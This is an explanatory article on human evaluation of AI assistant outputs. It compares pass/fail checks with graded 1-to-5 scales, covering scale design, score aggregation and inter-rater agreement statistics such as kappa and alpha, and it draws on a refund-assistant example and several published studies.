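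The count of passed checks can also mislead. A reply that leaves out postage scores four out of five, the same as the headphones reply, but only the wrong deadline in the headphones reply could cost a customer the refund. A rude reply containing all five facts scores five, because no check covers tone. Checks that pass or fail together also add little information. If the assistant gets all five facts right whenever it opens the policy page and all five wrong whenever it doesn't, one check would be as informative as all five.

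### Three ways to combine the checks

After reviewers finish the checks, the team has to combine the results into a figure for each version. The simplest is the share of all checks that pass. Another weights each check by importance. A third, which Husain and Shankar call the "pass all" rate, is the share of outputs that pass every check.

The choice can change which version wins. Suppose the shop uses the five checks above to review 100 replies from each of three versions, giving 6 points for the deadline and 1 point for each of the other facts.

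- Version A gets everything right in 50 replies and gets only the deadline wrong in the other 50.
- Version B gets everything right in 20 replies and leaves out only the refund date in the other 80.
- Version C gets everything right in 60 replies. In the other 40 it just links to the return form, so it passes one check and fails four.

| Version | Share of checks passed | Weighted points | Replies that pass every check |
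|---|---|---|---|
| A | **90%** | 70% | 50% |
| B | 84% | **92%** | 20% |
| C | 68% | 64% | **60%** |

Each method ranks a different version first. Version A passes the largest share of checks, even though it misinforms half its customers, because a wrong deadline counts no more than a missing refund date. Version B gets the most weighted points because it never gets the deadline wrong. Version C has the highest pass-all rate because that measure doesn't account for how badly the other 40 replies fail. Version B comes last on the pass-all rate because of a small but frequent omission.

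Weighting the checks takes severity into account again, but someone has to choose the weights. In this example, version B scores higher than version A once the deadline counts for more than 1.6 times as much as each other fact. Most people would accept a weight that high for the deadline. Where the weights are less obvious, two reasonable people could choose different ones and reach opposite conclusions from the same labels.

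A wrong fact may also deserve a heavier penalty than a missing one. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), which announces a legal test set from a company that makes AI for lawyers, describes such a scheme. A response earns points for each requirement it meets, weighted by importance, and loses points for faults such as invented facts. Its score is the net total divided by the most points a response can earn. If the shop deducted 6 points for stating a wrong deadline, version A would fall from 70% to 40%, while version C, which only omits the deadline, would stay at 64%.

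Husain and Shankar discourage complicated weighted scores. They describe dashboards on which a composite score rises from 3.2 to 3.7 in a week and everyone feels good without knowing what improved for users. They prefer the pass-all rate, with the rate for each check available underneath. Related checks can also be grouped, with a pass-all rate for each group. For an apartment leasing assistant, they suggest that the groups could be conversation flow, handoffs to human staff and rescheduling.

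The pass-all rate is easy to explain, but it depends heavily on the number of checks. If an assistant passes each check 95% of the time and the checks are independent, it passes all of them in 77% of replies with five checks, 60% with ten and 36% with twenty. A team that adds checks will see its pass-all rate fall even if the assistant hasn't changed. Reviewers' mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a reviewer wrongly fails 2% of the checks that should pass, a perfect reply has only a 67% chance of passing all twenty.

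Anthropic lists several ways to combine results from multiple graders: weighted scoring, requiring every grader to pass, and hybrids of the two. A hybrid suits the refund assistant well. The shop could require every reply to pass the deadline check and measure progress by the share of the remaining checks passed. Yan similarly separates criteria that block a release from criteria the team hopes to keep improving.

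### A test with practising lawyers

All of these methods assume that the checks together capture what makes an output good. The strongest evidence against that assumption comes from law. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to judge AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks from Harvey's test set. A language model wrote drafts for each task at three quality levels (excellent, good and intermediate). Each lawyer switched from task to task between scoring three drafts against an expert-written rubric and comparing the same kind of drafts in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments.

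The researchers then measured how well each method recovered the intended order of the three levels, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the right order and −1 for the reverse. The average correlation across tasks was 0.908 for pairwise comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. The median time was 4.73 minutes to score a draft with a rubric and 1.92 minutes to make a pairwise comparison.

The two methods differed much less on individual judgments than those correlations suggest. The lawyers preferred the higher-level draft in 66.9% of comparisons, and it scored higher on the rubric in 54.2%, counting ties as half. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task, and pooling them magnifies a modest advantage. A majority of 17 independent judgments is right about 93% of the time if each has a 67% chance of being right, but only about 64% if each has a 54% chance.

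More reviewers might not have fixed the rubrics. Yang and colleagues point out that additional scores bring the average closer to what the rubric measures, which may not be the intended quality.

The rubrics had between 2 and 26 criteria per task. Lawyers awarded full or partial points for each criterion and deducted points for faults, so the rubrics weren't pure lists of yes/no checks. The result therefore applies most directly to weighted points and doesn't test the pass-all rate or a single overall verdict. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results, so the penalties don't explain the poor recovery.

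About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, which is a better clue. Even when excellent drafts were compared with intermediate ones, the excellent draft earned more points on a criterion 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. The researchers examined 84 rubric items and found that most concerned the qualities they had varied, mainly completeness. Plausibly, the weaker drafts usually made the required points too, but in less depth, and checking whether a point is present doesn't measure how well a lawyer has argued it.

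The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the researchers created the quality levels by prompting. They asked the model to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects at once, such as depth and precision, whereas real drafts are often strong in one respect and weak in another. The better drafts were also almost always longer, so always picking the longer draft would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons.

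In a follow-up with 300 comparisons, lawyers judged the excellent drafts against new lower-level drafts that were longer. The excellent drafts' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Under a simple model, about 66% of their original advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of this preference for length may be legitimate, since a longer draft can contain more analysis, but the result makes pairwise comparison seem less reliable as a measure of legal quality.

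The study also used only one set of rubrics and tested it against pairwise comparison, not 1-to-5 scores. The results are therefore a reason to doubt that a list of criteria captures expert judgment, but not a reason to prefer graded scores to labels. The time saved also depends on the number of drafts. Three drafts make three pairs, but six make fifteen, and at the median times, comparing all fifteen pairs would take about as long as scoring each of the six drafts once. Teams with many drafts can save time by comparing only some of the pairs.

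Direct comparisons with graded scores are more favourable to checks. In *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, Google researchers replaced rating scales with a larger set of precise yes/no questions about answers on diabetes, heart disease and obesity. Agreement rose among both experts and non-experts, and the reviews took about half the time. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the questions covered everything that matters in a health answer, and incomplete coverage seems to have been the problem with the legal rubrics. Automated judges show a similar limit. In *Ask, Don’t Judge* (2026), yes/no questions matched or beat strong existing methods overall, but NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions* points out that they did worse than a single graded judgment on relevance, a broad quality that is hard to split into separate checks.

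## Scores from 1 to 5: what the numbers mean and how many points to use

Relevance and tone are hard to split into yes/no questions, so teams often rate such qualities from 1 to 5. The reviewer reads a reply and picks the number that seems to fit their impression of it. Without further instructions, each reviewer decides individually where a 3 ends and a 4 begins.

### How reviewers' habits affect scores

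Some reviewers avoid the ends of the scale. A person who saves 1 for terrible outputs and 5 for perfect ones has three scores left for everything else, and a person who finds the choice tiring may give nearly everything a 3. Either habit leaves part of the scale mostly unused, as crowding at 4 and 5 did in the earlier example.

Avoiding extreme scores does more harm when a decision depends on them. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) looks for this bias towards middle scores in automated judges that score clinical tests, because a mistake near the end of the scale can change the result of a patient's screening.

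Scores can also crowd at the top because most of the outputs deserve high scores. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), people scored summaries from 1 to 7 for repetition, and most of the scores were 7s. Most of the summaries didn't repeat anything, so more points on the scale wouldn't have helped.

Reviewers differ in how strict they are, which shifts all of their scores up or down. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, had 40 crowd workers rate the readability of chatbot replies on a six-point scale. The intraclass correlation between the workers' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.75 when the calculation ignored steady differences in strictness and 0.59 when it counted them as disagreement. The workers agreed more about which replies were more readable than about what scores to give them.

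Reviewers may also let their overall impression of a reply influence their score on every dimension, which psychologists call the halo effect. A reviewer charmed by the friendly headphones reply might give it a 4 for accuracy as well as for tone. The effect is hard to prove, because good writers tend to be good at several things. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), trained human markers' scores for different traits of the same essay correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. After a statistical model had accounted for the quality of the essays and the strictness of the markers, the remaining correlations were between 0 and 0.26. But when the researchers fitted the model to human and AI scores together, the remaining correlations for the same markers rose to between 0.36 and 0.59. A team that sees accuracy and tone scores rise together therefore can't conclude much about its reviewers. It can still easily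 reduce the risk by having them score a whole batch for accuracy before they score any of it for tone.

### Writing a description for each score

A scale description is the written definition or example attached to a point on the scale. For refund replies, the shop could use these five, and tell reviewers to give the lowest score whose description fits:

| Score | Description | Ambiguity it removes |
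|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every fact is correct, and an employee could send the reply unchanged. | A 5 doesn't require perfection. |
| 4 | Every fact is correct and the customer can complete the return, but the reply needs rewording. | Clumsy writing costs one point, not two or three. |
| 3 | Every stated fact is correct, but the customer would have to ask again, for example because the deadline is missing. | A missing deadline is less serious than a wrong one. |
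| 2 | A stated fact is wrong, but relying on it wouldn't cost the customer money. | Wrong facts differ in seriousness. |
| 1 | A stated fact is wrong, and relying on it could cost the customer money. | A friendly tone can't make up for a wrong deadline. |

The reviewer gave the headphones reply a 3 when scoring only by impression. With the descriptions, it gets a 1, because a customer who believes the 30-day figure could lose the refund. The descriptions also make 1 an ordinary score with a definite use, so a cautious reviewer has less reason to avoid it.

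A reviewer can find the score by checking, in order of seriousness, whether any wrong fact could cost money, whether any other fact is wrong, whether something is missing, and whether the wording needs work. These checks make the scale easier to apply, but an insulting reply with all the right facts gets a 4, so the shop would need a separate score for tone. Reviewers could still disagree about a reply that says "about two weeks".

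Score descriptions made up mostly of adjectives leave raters more room to disagree, for example about what counts as exceptional. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), two people rated 300 machine-written passages on a scale where a 5 was "exceptionally clear, coherent, and well-structured" and a 4 was clear and well organised with few errors. Their scores differed by 0.82 points on average. The descriptions may have helped somewhat, but nobody rated the passages without them for comparison.

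The meaning of a 3 also changes from scale to scale. It was "Good" in that study, but "Neutral" for content in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, where annotators compared a model's next message in a conversation with one by a professional writer. The instructions allowed a content score of at most 3 for a model's message that contained all the writer's information but was wordier, and required a 3 for an unreadable one. A complete but wordy message and gibberish could therefore get the same content score, although a separate question about reasonableness would usually distinguish them. A "can't rate" option would have kept the gibberish out of the average.

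### Two versions that both average 3

Even with careful descriptions, scores only show order. On the refund scale, the step from 1 to 2 spares a customer a possible loss, while the step from 4 to 5 spares an employee some editing, and there is no reason to think the two steps are equal. Statisticians use the word "ordinal" for data that have an order but no fixed distances between values. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026), a guide for researchers who study how people use computers, points out that one could rename the scores 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information.

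Suppose the shop reviews 100 replies from each of two versions. All of the old version's replies get a 3. The new version gets fifty 1s and fifty 5s.

| Figure reported | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Share at 4 or above | 0% | 50% |
| Full distribution | 100% at 3 | 50% at 1, 50% at 5 |

The two versions have equal means only because of the numbers chosen as labels. With Syiem and Velloso's alternative numbers, the old version would average 7 and the new one 21. The share of replies scoring 4 or above doesn't change with the labels, but it makes the new version look better and leaves out the fifty replies that could cost customers money. Only the full distribution shows that the old version's replies always leave the customer with another question, while the new version's are either ready to send or harmful.

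An ordinal model estimates the distances between scores instead of assuming that they are equal. Syiem and Velloso recommend one kind, the cumulative link model, which is essentially the threshold model from earlier with its thresholds estimated from the data. It estimates how far quality has shifted between versions. Its simplest form assumes that quality varies equally widely in both versions, so it would show no difference between the two versions in the table. The analyst has to let the spread vary between versions to detect that difference.

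Allowing each version its own spread can change the ranking, and not always helpfully. Suppose reviewers perceive the old version's replies as having a mean quality of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the new version's as having a mean of 4.8 with a standard deviation of 2.5. They round each impression to the nearest score from 1 to 5. If quality follows a normal curve, the old version's scores average 4.32 and the new version's average 3.97, because many of the new version's best replies are well above 5 in quality but can only score 5. An ordinal model with separate spreads would rank the new version first because its mean quality is higher. But the scores don't record how far above 5 those replies were, so the model infers it from the assumed shape of the curve. About 18% of the new version's replies score 1 or 2, compared with 2% of the old version's, so the shop has good reason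 to keep the old one.

Ordinal models are more clearly useful when different people review different outputs, because they can adjust for strictness. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits such a model, known as a many-facet Rasch model, to 1-to-5 scores for summaries:

$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

The left side compares the chances of two neighbouring scores, such as 4 and 3. On the right, $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the strictness of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of scoring well on dimension $d$, and $\tau_c$ is the threshold between scores $c$ and $c+1$. If an average rater is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4, a rater who is one unit stricter gives the 4 only 27% of the time when choosing between those two scores. To tell whether low scores come from a strict rater or a bad batch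 of outputs, the team needs to have raters score some of the same outputs or assign outputs at random.

The same kind of model can reveal scores that reviewers don't really use. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies it to ratings of hateful comments, uses the order of the thresholds to judge whether the response options work properly. If the threshold between 3 and 4 is lower than the one between 2 and 3, then 3 is not the most likely score at any level of quality. The team should then rewrite the description for 3 or merge that score with 2 or 4.

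Few researchers analyse scores this way. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and found ten uses of cumulative link models and 84 of t-tests, which compare means. They also found 61 uses of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test subtracts one score from another before ranking the differences, so it isn't strictly safe for ordinal data, though many people think it is.

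A product team doesn't need a Rasch model for every comparison. If the same people reviewed both versions and the score distributions have similar shapes, comparing means will usually give the same ranking as an ordinal model. The team should check the distributions before relying on the means.

### What averaging assumes about reviewers

Averaging scores has other problems besides unequal steps. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, use economic theory to ask when average ratings reflect which system people prefer. They treat each rating as an estimate of utility, meaning how good the text seems to the reader, and a system's average rating as an estimate of its expected utility. These averages rank systems correctly only if reviewers' preferences satisfy several conditions.

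Even if reviewers perceive the steps as equal, rounding can give the less useful system the higher average score. Suppose a reviewer perceives utility on a continuous range from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number. Every text from system X has a utility of 3.0 and gets a 3. Half of system Y's texts have a utility of 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half have a utility of 3.1 and get a 4. Y gets the higher average score, 3.5 to 3.0, even though its average utility is only 2.6, compared with 3.0 for X.

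Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that such reversals are possible and note that the systems must be close in quality, as they often are in practice. But the reversal in this example also requires texts whose perceived quality bunches just above or just below a threshold. If a system's perceived quality follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of at least half a point, rounding up adds almost exactly half a point to its average, so the error cancels when the team compares two such systems. The main exception is near the ends of the scale, where there is no further score to round to.

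Catastrophic failures are a more serious problem for averages. Under the theory, a person who prefers system X to system Y should still prefer X's mixture after the same share of outputs from a third system is mixed into both. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider a third system that sometimes produces offensive text. A company might find both mixtures unusable and no longer care which is better, yet one would still have the higher average. This gives the shop another reason to count 1s separately.

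Averaging scores across people also assumes that they use the scale in the same way. Suppose two reviewers give the old version a 3 and the new version a 4, while a third gives the old version a 5 and the new one a 2. The average falls from 3.67 to 3.33, although two of the three prefer the new version. The third reviewer may have found the new version much worse, or may just use more of the scale than the others. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on an earlier proof that ratings are comparable if, among other conditions, everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outputs and gives them the same two scores. Translators can come close to that by showing reviewers a correct and an incorrect translation. Nobody can do the same for short stories, because there are too many ways to write a good one.

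Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore recommend continuous scales with examples at both ends for tasks like translation, and a different method for open-ended writing, in which a reviewer reads some text from two systems and estimates the probability of preferring one system over the other. They tested this method on stories by humans and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They expected five results, including that readers would prefer each model to the next smallest. The probability method produced all five, while averaging 1-to-5 ratings produced two.

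This is good evidence against averaged ratings of stories if the expected results were right. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky took the expected results from earlier research. One result conflicted with them: reviewers rated the largest model above human writers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe this as likely incorrect, but it might have been the reviewers' honest opinion. The experiment is also weak evidence about scales with descriptions as concrete as the ones for refunds, which leave reviewers much less room to disagree about what a 1 is.

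### How many points should a scale have?

A five-point scale gives more information about average quality than a three-point scale, but only if reviewers can tell the points apart. In a psychology study that tested this, *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate the service at a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points and on a scale from 0 to 100. Between one and three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings.

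| Points on the scale | Correlation between first and second ratings | Correlation with an overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Scales with two to four points did worst, and adding points beyond about seven helped little. The differences were small, though. Repeat ratings were not significantly more consistent with five points than with two, and none of the differences in the last column was significant. Participants liked the ten-point scale best. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) reached a similar conclusion in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories* and suggested four to seven points. They warned that offering more options than people can tell apart may add error.

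These results apply only partly to reviewing AI outputs. Each of Preston and Colman's participants rated a place they had chosen themselves, so a habit of giving high scores made the repeat ratings look more consistent. When several people review the same reply, that habit adds noise to the scores.

Santhanam and Shaikh's study of chatbot replies is closer to evaluating AI outputs, and it seems to favour much finer scales. Workers used either a six-point scale or a scale from 0 to 999, on which they scored each reply relative to a human-written one worth 100. Agreement was higher on the finer scale, at 0.95 instead of 0.59 for readability and 0.92 instead of 0.77 for coherence, although the 0.95 was not statistically significant. The task took 43 minutes on average with the finer scale and 33 with the six-point scale.

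The finer scale may not explain the higher agreement, because the workers also had a reference reply to compare with. When a formula set the reference value for each conversation instead of leaving it at 100, agreement on coherence was 0.81, barely higher than on the six-point scale. The correlation between readability and coherence rose from 0.1 on the six-point scale to 0.79 with the reference fixed at 100. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that workers stayed close to the reference number. If so, some of the extra agreement came from everyone starting at 100.

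*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of rating scales. Twelve graduate students each scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with about a week or more between sessions. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, covered sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and general instructions. Six language models also scored every item on all three scales, and the researchers compared the average human and model scores for each item.

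| Scale | Agreement among people | Agreement among models | Agreement between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

All of these values are intraclass correlations. The first two columns are for panel averages, so a single reviewer would be less reliable. People and models agreed best on the 0–5 scale overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–10 scale was best for general instructions and the 0–100 scale for sentence similarity.

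This result supports a five-point scale less than it seems to. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a reviewer could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100. They therefore compared numeric ranges rather than the number of distinct scores available. They had no pass/fail condition, so the study can't show whether 0–5 scores are better than labels. Agreement with language models is also a different goal from detecting differences in quality.

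The 0.013 gap in agreement between the 0–5 and 0–100 scales is also too small to matter much, because with 150 items each agreement figure has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The dip at 0–10 is more noticeable, but a few people may account for much of it. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six women barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.932.

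The evidence more firmly supports keeping the same scale throughout a series of reviews. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range and checked whether the model had given an item the same score on all three scales. Agreement averaged 0.958 for moral choices but only 0.740 for open-ended instructions. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) likewise finds that the best number of points for a model depends on the task. When models rated the sentiment of texts, their scores agreed least with human labels on three-point scales. When they rated political leaning, agreement fell as the number of points rose from 3 to 21. Both results concern models, and people may react differently to a new scale.

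*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* offers a more practical way to choose the number of points, which is to run a pilot and choose a scale for each quality separately. After two paid pilots, the researchers kept five points for whether two messages had the same content, three for whether they had the same style, and two for whether the model's message was a reasonable way to continue. They had also tried finer scales and pairwise comparison for reasonableness, but annotators struggled to rank one reasonable message above another because they felt that a message either made sense or didn't. The paper reports these as impressions from the pilots and gives no figures comparing the scales.

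The two-point scale suited the annotators, but its labels did little to separate the models. Every model except a deliberately random one scored well above 80% of the maximum for reasonableness, and the researchers ended up using the label mainly as a sanity check. These percentages overstate how often messages were reasonable, because the researchers recorded "unreasonable" as 1 and "reasonable" as 5. A model with no reasonable messages would still get 20% of the maximum, and a model that scores 80% has produced reasonable messages only 75% of the time.

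## Whether reviewers agree more on pass/fail labels or on graded scores

Two reviewers usually give the same pass/fail label more often than they give the same 1-to-5 score. Much of the difference arises because pass/fail labels offer fewer ways to disagree, so it does not prove that labels are more reliable, although teams sometimes treat it as proof. A finer scale allows a smaller sample, but if reviewers are less consistent with scores than with labels, the extra noise can cancel that advantage.

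### Why merging scores raises agreement

Merging graded scores into pass/fail labels can increase raw agreement (the share of outputs on which both reviewers gave the same answer) but can't reduce it, because two reviewers who gave the same score always end up with the same label. Suppose one reviewer gives a refund reply a 4 and another gives it a 5. If the shop counts every 4 and 5 as a pass, the two reviewers now agree.

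Two reviewers who click at random without reading the replies agree about 50% of the time on pass/fail labels and about 20% of the time on 1-to-5 scores. If each of them instead clicks "pass" 95% of the time, still without reading the replies, they agree on about 90% of them.

The rule applies only to scores that are merged afterwards. Reviewers who can choose only pass or fail may think about the reply differently, so they could agree less on labels collected separately than on merged scores, or even than on the original scores. Something similar can happen with automated judges. For *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how language models use what they remember about a user, researchers tried rubrics with different numbers of points on three judge models, and the five-point rubric produced the highest exact agreement.

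### Cohen's kappa

To find out how much of the agreement is luck, statisticians compare it with what the reviewers' own habits would produce at random. Cohen's kappa does this for two reviewers:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept their own pass rate but assigned labels at random.

Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 refund replies:

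| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer passes** | 92 | 3 |
| **First reviewer fails** | 3 | 2 |

They agree on 94 replies. But each of them passes 95%, so luck alone would produce agreement of $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$. Kappa is

$$\frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37.$$

If each reviewer had passed half the replies and they had still disagreed on six, kappa would have been 0.88.

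The low figure reflects a problem for a shop that is looking for failures. Each reviewer failed five replies, but they had only two of those in common. If the shop relied on either reviewer alone, its list of failures would include three replies that the other reviewer passed.

Kappa is also very uncertain when failures are rare. With 100 replies split as in the table, its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to nearly 0.8. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* reports a more extreme case, in which reviewers scored 110 chatbot answers to questions from surgical patients. On each of two clinical rubrics, they gave the same score to all but two answers (98.2%). Because nearly all the scores were the same, kappa was 0.49, with an interval from slightly below 0 to 1. Neither figure is strong evidence of whether those reviewers would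 agree on a dangerous answer, because they saw so few.

A team in this position should report the full table of agreements and disagreements. It could also have two people review a batch with more suspected failures, though the kappa from that batch wouldn't apply to ordinary traffic.

### Partial credit for close scores

Plain kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as just as serious a disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives bigger disagreements more weight:

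$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of outputs that get score $i$ from one reviewer and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The usual weight is the squared difference, $w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 has a weight of 1, and one between 1 and 5 has a weight of 16. With only two categories, weighted and plain kappa are identical.

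Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but works with any number of reviewers, and it doesn't require everyone to judge every output:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two judgments of the same output, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two judgments drawn at random from the whole pool. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement, for example by counting mismatched labels or squaring the difference between scores. For the 100 refund replies, alpha is also about 0.37.

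The choice of statistic can decide which format looks more reliable. Take two reviewers who have the same thresholds and whose perceptions of quality follow a normal curve and correlate at 0.6. The threshold model then gives these figures:

| What the reviewers record | Raw agreement | Plain kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, half of outputs pass | 70% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Pass/fail, 90% of outputs pass | **88%** | 0.32 | 0.32 |
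| Five well-spread scores | 37% | 0.19 | **0.56** |

The reviewers perceive quality equally well in all three rows, but labels have much higher raw agreement and unweighted kappa, while scores have higher weighted kappa. Raw agreement rises and kappa falls between the two rows of labels, so a drop in kappa after the assistant improves doesn't mean that reviewers have become careless.

Weighted kappa is more useful for a team that averages its scores, since giving a 4 instead of a 5 hardly changes the average. If the team sends every 4 to the customer and holds back every 3, it should check how often reviewers agree on whether an output scores at least 4. To compare the formats fairly, an ordinal model can estimate the correlation between reviewers' underlying judgments from either pass/fail labels or graded scores. In this example, the estimate would be about 0.6 for both, given enough outputs.

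The results in *Autorubric* could easily be misread as showing that reviewers agree more on graded scores than on pass/fail labels. In its second round of labelling, weighted kappas for graded helpfulness, satisfaction and naturalness were between 0.78 and 0.87, compared with 0.62 for the two-valued accuracy label. But the weighted kappas gave partial credit for near misses, which isn't possible with a two-valued label, and the criteria were different too. *Autorubric* doesn't judge its average across the criteria against any standard, because that average mixes weighted and unweighted figures.

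Averaging over reviewers creates a similar trap. If one reviewer's scores have reliability $r$, the average of $k$ reviewers' scores has reliability

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters assessed chatbot answers about kidney disease. The reliability of accuracy scores was 0.65 for a single rater, and averaging all five raters' scores raised it to the reported 0.90. The kappa for safety codes was 0.85, so safety looks more reliable than accuracy when compared with a single rater's scores but less reliable when compared with the five-rater average.

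### Yes/no and multiple-choice questions about research papers

A recent exercise shows how much of a gap in raw agreement can disappear after correcting for chance. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined how language researchers report human evaluation. Before dividing up the papers, three contributors each answered 155 questions about the same five papers, and the researchers compared their answers with those the two lead authors had agreed on.

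| Type of question | Questions per person | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 115 | 81% | 0.51 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | 30 | 69% | 0.52 |
| Multiple choice, several answers | 10 | 53% | 0.46 |

Raw agreement is 12 percentage points higher on yes/no questions than on single-answer multiple-choice questions, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is no higher. The figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement of about 61% on the yes/no questions and 35% on the single-answer ones.

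A few annotators coded research papers in this exercise; they didn't review AI outputs, and their multiple-choice options weren't grades on a scale. The near-tie is also uncertain, because a sample paragraph later in the paper, which the researchers offer as a model of good reporting, gives 73% and 0.54 for yes/no questions but only 0.25 to 0.3 for multiple choice. The exercise illustrates the arithmetic well, but it can't establish which format reviewers apply more consistently.

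Many published evaluations don't report how far their reviewers agreed, so they can't show which format produces more agreement. Among the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read in full, 26% collected binary judgments, 22% used agree/disagree-type scales and 21% used numeric scales. Only about half of the papers that reported having more than one annotator also reported how far the annotators agreed.

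### The same question in two formats

The cleanest way to compare the two formats is to ask reviewers the same question about the same outputs and change only the answer options. Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) did this in *GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, while building a service that ranked language models by human ratings. They took 360 answers that the language model T5-11B had written to questions from a standard test set. Crowd workers judged the answers once with two options and once with five, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Three workers judged each answer, and the researchers repeated the exercise on three different weekdays.

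The researchers converted the labels to 0 and 1 and the five categories to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Then they measured how much the model's overall score varied, using either the average or the majority vote for each answer. The number of options made little difference, though averaging five-category ratings gave slightly more stable scores than the other combinations.

Even that slight edge may not mean that people judged more consistently. For a given average, ratings on a range from 0 to 1 vary most when they are all 0s and 1s, so ratings of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 automatically reduce the variance. They might also reduce the difference in scores between a good model and a bad one, but an experiment on only one model can't detect that. The experiment also measured how stable the total was, not how often two people agreed about an answer.

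How the researchers spread the labels mattered much more. For the same number of labels, totals were noticeably more stable when each answer got one label than when a third as many answers got three labels each. This fits the earlier finding about translations, where covering more material also worked better than getting second opinions.

### Specific yes/no labels against broad ratings

A larger comparison came out clearly in favour of yes/no labels, but it changed the questions along with the format. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, with about 30 messages in each. Paid annotators then judged the conversations in several ways:

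- For the yes/no method, called ABC-Eval, they marked every chatbot message for 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself or ignoring what the user had just said.
- They rated every chatbot message from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as consistency and relevance.
- They rated each conversation as a whole from 1 to 5 on the same eight qualities.

A second annotator repeated the work on 100 conversations. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was higher for most of the yes/no labels than for most of the ratings. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports alphas for the paid annotators' whole-conversation ratings that range from 0.13 for grammar to 0.41 for informativeness.

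Several yes/no labels also distinguished the chatbots better than ratings did. With 32 conversations per chatbot, the self-contradiction label differed significantly in five of the six pairs of chatbots. Consistency ratings differed significantly in two pairs, whether annotators rated messages or whole conversations. Relevance was an exception, as it was with the automated judges described earlier. Message ratings of relevance differed significantly in three pairs, and each of the related yes/no labels did so in two.

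"Does this message contradict something the bot said earlier?" is much narrower than "how consistent is this message, from 1 to 5?", so the experiment can't separate the effect of having two options from the effect of knowing exactly what to look for. A fairer test would ask one group whether a message contradicts an earlier one and another group how badly it does so.

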